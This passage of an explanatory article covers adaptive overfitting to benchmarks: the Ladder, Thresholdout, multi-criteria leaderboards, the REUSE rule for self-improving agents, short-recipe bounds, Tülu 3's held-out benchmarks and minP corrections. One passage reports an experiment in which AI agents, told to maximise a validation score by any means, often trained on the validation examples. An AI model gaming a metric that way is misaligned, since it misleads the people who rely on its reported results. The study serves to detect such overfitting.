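The remaining lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On a test with 500 questions, the lists that survive step 3 score about 51.8% on average. If 50 lists survive out of 100, their majority vote will score about

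$$\Phi\big((2 \times 0.518 - 1)\sqrt{50}\big) \approx 60\%$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal probability. The same calculation for larger numbers of lists gives these results:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 79% | 50% |

Picking the best list soon stops helping, but the vote keeps improving. Only the final submission uses earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough to cause this damage.

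Ordinary analysis can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 features, none of them related to the label. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and held-out data. A classifier built from the 500 strongest scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%. The chat-model team would do much the same if it tried small changes to the reward one at a time, kept those that helped on its 500 questions, and then tested the combination on the same questions.

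### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a score only when it is clearly better than the last one:

1. Choose a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point.
2. Score each submission on the hidden questions, but don't publish the result yet.
3. If it beats the entrant's best published score by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

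This defeats the random lists because few of them set a new record, and each record makes the next one less likely. The entrant therefore can't identify most of the lucky lists. With $n$ questions and $k$ submissions, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however the entrant chooses the submissions. On a leaderboard that publishes every score, the error can be on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and entrants learn almost nothing about submissions that don't set a record.

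A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically by requiring a submission to beat the previous best by one standard error. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The ranking barely changed, so the method did no harm, but this competition had little overfitting to prevent.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, called Thresholdout, gives answers from the training data whenever it can:

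1. Set a tolerance, such as four percentage points, and a budget for how often the analyst may overfit.
2. For each model the analyst submits, calculate its score on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the tolerance, give or take some random noise, report the training score.
4. If they differ by more, report the held-out score with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
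5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on any one test example. With enough held-out data, every answer is very likely to be close to the truth until the budget runs out, even if the analyst bases each model on all the previous answers. In the simulation with meaningless features, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the features did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

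### Why do few leaderboards use these methods?

One reason is that the guarantees require very large test sets. Suppose the chat-model team sets a budget of ten and wants 100 answers from Thresholdout, all correct to within five points with 95% confidence. The published formula requires about 55 million questions. The Ladder requires about 40,000 for 100 submissions, with a five-point step and a total error of up to ten points. Both methods worked in experiments with 10,000 examples or fewer, and Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use. But an operator who uses other values loses the guarantee.

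The methods are also inconvenient for developers, who want to know how their failed attempts scored. They are easy to get around, too. An entrant with several accounts can collect more feedback, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Many language-model benchmarks publish their answers, so developers can score their own models as often as they like.

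Operators may also have seen little need for protection, since the ImageNet retests and the Kaggle competitions showed little overfitting from reuse. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse may cause little overfitting because researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

### More than one way to be best

That explanation works less well when a benchmark reports several scores. Suppose a leaderboard shows helpfulness, brevity and safety separately. A model that doesn't set a record for average score may still be the best for someone who cares mostly about brevity. Many more submissions then count as improvements, and each one reveals something about the hidden questions.

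Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how large a test must be if users may weight the criteria as they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the test size must grow only with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of $\log k$, the test size must grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to a million triples $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by 100.

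They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a variant of the random lists. They generated thousands of random rules for deciding which of two models with complementary strengths answers each question, and combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's average score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

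| Benchmark | Score error, average only | Score error, task scores | False winners, average only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61.2% | 100% |

The score errors are 90th percentiles, so nine in ten attacks produced a smaller error. A false winner came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

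Allouah and Duchi designed the attack to mislead, using 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others. They do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Their remedy, the Frontier Ladder, releases a new set of scores only if it is clearly the best under some weighting. In a simplified test on HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a point reduced false winners to 8.4% with averages but only to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins reduce false winners further but can also hide real progress.

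### Agents that improve themselves on one benchmark

An AI agent that rewrites its own code and keeps whatever scores better is also reusing a test adaptively. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a rule called REUSE for this case. In each round, the agent suggests up to $K$ changes, and a separate program compares each changed system with the current one on a fixed set of hidden tasks. The agent learns only which change the program accepted, if any.

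The hidden tasks can therefore influence the agent only through the history of acceptances. REUSE divides its total error rate $\alpha$ among all the histories that could have occurred. In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances, each comparison gets

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)} \cdot \frac{1}{\binom{t-1}{p} K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets of rounds in which the $p$ acceptances could have happened. $K^p$ counts the changes the program could have accepted in those rounds, and the remaining factor of $K$ counts the current suggestions. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change accepted during the whole run is a real improvement.

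Sun and colleagues had a small language model adjust a program that predicts forest types, for 200 rounds with up to eight suggestions each. They repeated this 30 times with each rule, and counted an acceptance as false if the change brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results with 2,000 reused examples:

| Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Real gain at the end |
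|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Test each change at the 0.05 level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| Divide 0.05 equally among 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

REUSE did better than the equal division because it uses most of its error rate early, when large improvements are easiest to find. It gives a first-round comparison an error rate of 0.0016, 50 times the share under equal division. The experiment doesn't show that the allowance for histories was necessary, since the equal division ignores histories and also had no false acceptances.

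The false acceptances did little harm to the final program, either. Accepting the highest score gave the same real gain as REUSE, although the reused examples overstated that gain by 0.4 points. In this experiment, a team would have had little reason to use REUSE unless it wanted to claim that each change had helped, which would have required a rule of this kind.

### Does a short recipe rule out overfitting?

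Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer another explanation for why reuse often does little damage. A strategy that fits into a few words has no room for much detail about particular test examples. If a recipe has at most $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, then with probability $1-\delta$ every model built from such a recipe scores within

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

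of its true performance on $n$ validation examples. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 examples, this is about 20 points, which is too loose to be useful. Bertran and colleagues point out that the formula counts every possible string of tokens, while real recipes use a much smaller set of familiar terms.

They therefore tested the idea directly on eight tasks, including training a reward model on human preferences. One agent searched for a good model using a reused validation set, and another condensed its strategy into a short prompt. A fresh agent then built a model from the prompt and the training data. Like selective replay, the test depends on restarting an agent with no memory of the first attempt. With a 32-token prompt, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original's performance or beat it in 38 of 41 cases.

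The researchers also tried a form of the Ladder in which the agent learned only whether each model had set a new record. On all eight tasks, this agent did at least as well as one that saw full scores. This version also has a more useful guarantee. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven records, the margin of error is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. On the chat-model team's 500 questions, the margins would be about 7.5 and 15 points, far larger than the gains the team hopes to measure.

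To check that the method can detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents could not reproduce any of these 38 results, or 6 of the other 64.

This was blatant overfitting, since the agents often trained on the validation examples. The 5% criterion would miss smaller effects. For a preference share of 56%, it allows a gap of 2.8 points, while picking the best of five equally good rewards inflates the result by only about 1.6 points. A short recipe can also overfit if the benchmark covers only a few settings. For example, the special branch for degree 2 in one of Gallego's programs would easily fit into 32 tokens.

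### A second set of benchmarks

The simplest approach is to hold some tests back until the end. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tülu 3*, where they trained chat models in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They chose their data, algorithms and settings using one set of benchmarks, and didn't look at their scores on a second set during development. The second set covers the same skills with different benchmarks and separately designed prompts. The table shows the smaller model's scores after the first stage and at the end.

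| Skill | Development benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 65.9 → 68.2 | 31.9 → 35.7 |
| Reasoning | 67.9 → 66.0 | 56.2 → 59.3 |
| Mathematics | 31.5 → 43.7 | 32.3 → 35.4 |
| Coding | 86.2 → 83.9 | 11.5 → 7.4 |
| Following precise instructions | 72.8 → 82.4 | 17.6 → 24.3 |

On average, the gains carried over to unseen benchmarks, but much of the gain in mathematics did not. The larger model gained 9.3 points on MATH, the development benchmark, and 0.1 on the unseen one. Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent. They think the main cause was formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models kept using it when it wasn't requested. This interfered with their reasoning and with the automatic extraction of their answers.

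In the tests of precise instruction following, leaving out a set of synthetic training data lowered the score on the development benchmark, IFEval, from 72.8 to 53.6, but the score on the unseen version changed only from 17.6 to 18.0. Judging by IFEval alone, the team would have credited those data with a 19-point gain. Lambert and colleagues also suspect that models generally overfit to IFEval, because all the models they tested scored far lower on the unseen version. That is weaker evidence, since the new instructions may simply be harder. For example, one requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

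The unseen set has no safety benchmark, so the team could not check whether its choices had overfitted on safety, the skill closest to alignment.

Some later open-model projects kept the practice, at least for base models. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, held out four benchmarks, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports development and held-out scores separately. But all three projects held out MMLU-Pro, and developers who read earlier results may choose methods that did well on it. A benchmark can also change roles between projects, as when *Olmo 3* held out BigBench-Hard, which the Tülu 3 team had used for development.

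### Correcting a choice among five rewards

If the chat-model team has no unused questions, it can correct its statistics instead. Suppose it chooses five rewards in advance, trains a model with each, and has judges compare every model with the old one on the same 500 questions. The new models win 56.0%, 54.4%, 53.0%, 51.6% and 50.2% of the comparisons. Taken alone, the best result has a one-sided p-value of 0.0037.

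The minP adjustment, which Mandl and colleagues used for analysis choices, corrects this p-value by simulating the same search in data without a real effect:

1. For each question, toss a coin. If it lands heads, reverse all five verdicts on that question.
2. Recalculate the five p-values and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. The corrected p-value is the share of repeats in which the smallest p-value was 0.0037 or lower.

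Reversing the five verdicts together preserves the correlation between the rewards. If the rewards' scores correlate at 0.5, the corrected p-value is about 0.016, and at 0.9 it is about 0.009. The cruder Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, gives 0.018 in both cases. The team can therefore claim that at least one new reward beats the old model.

The adjustment is valid only if the team chose all five rewards before seeing any verdicts. If the team plans to use each round of results to design the next five rewards, it needs a method like REUSE, which would set the significance threshold for each first-round comparison at only 0.0025. The 56% result would narrowly miss that threshold.

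A confidence set can answer the separate question of whether the winning reward is the best of the five. The set is a list of candidates that contains the true best with, say, 95% probability. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference between two of the five shares has a standard error of about 2.2 points. After correcting for comparisons with four other rewards, the team can rule out a reward only if it is at least about 4.8 points behind the winner. Only the lowest-scoring reward is that far behind, so four of the five could still be the best.

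*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, applies confidence sets to language-model rankings. On data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the reported winner was truly the best model 0–58% of the time, depending on the task, and the 95% confidence sets contained between 8 and 35 models. This gives little support for calling one model "the best", although reporting the wrong winner matters little if the leading models are nearly equal.

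The team may also have choices in the analysis, such as two metrics, two ways to treat ties, and human or AI judges. With five rewards, these choices give 40 specifications, and a multiverse analysis reports the results of all of them. A specification curve plots the 40 results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one, so readers can see whether, say, every large gain comes from the AI judge. The team can also redraw the curve after random reversals like those in minP and compare the medians. This tests whether the results as a whole are better than chance, while minP tests only the best one.

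The team still decides which specifications count as reasonable, and can dilute an unwelcome result by adding many weak specifications. These corrections also require a complete list of what the team tried. Without one, readers have to rely on something like Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve.

### What if the measure is wrong?

Each of these methods tests whether the same measure would give a similar result on new data, but not whether it is the right measure. If the judges simply like bullet points, a reward that makes the model add them will keep its advantage on new questions, and a larger test will only make that advantage more likely to be statistically significant.

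Corrections for multiple testing don't change this. With enough questions, the bullet-point reward would pass minP, set a record on the Ladder and satisfy REUSE. A multiverse analysis might reveal the problem, but only if one of its metrics doesn't reward bullet points.

The second set of benchmarks for Tülu 3 could reveal more than new questions from the first set because it measured the same skills in a different way. More questions from MATH would have kept rewarding the LaTeX habit, which the other mathematics benchmark exposed. The scores alone couldn't show whether the models had become worse at mathematics or were only formatting their answers differently, so Lambert and colleagues had to read what the models had written.
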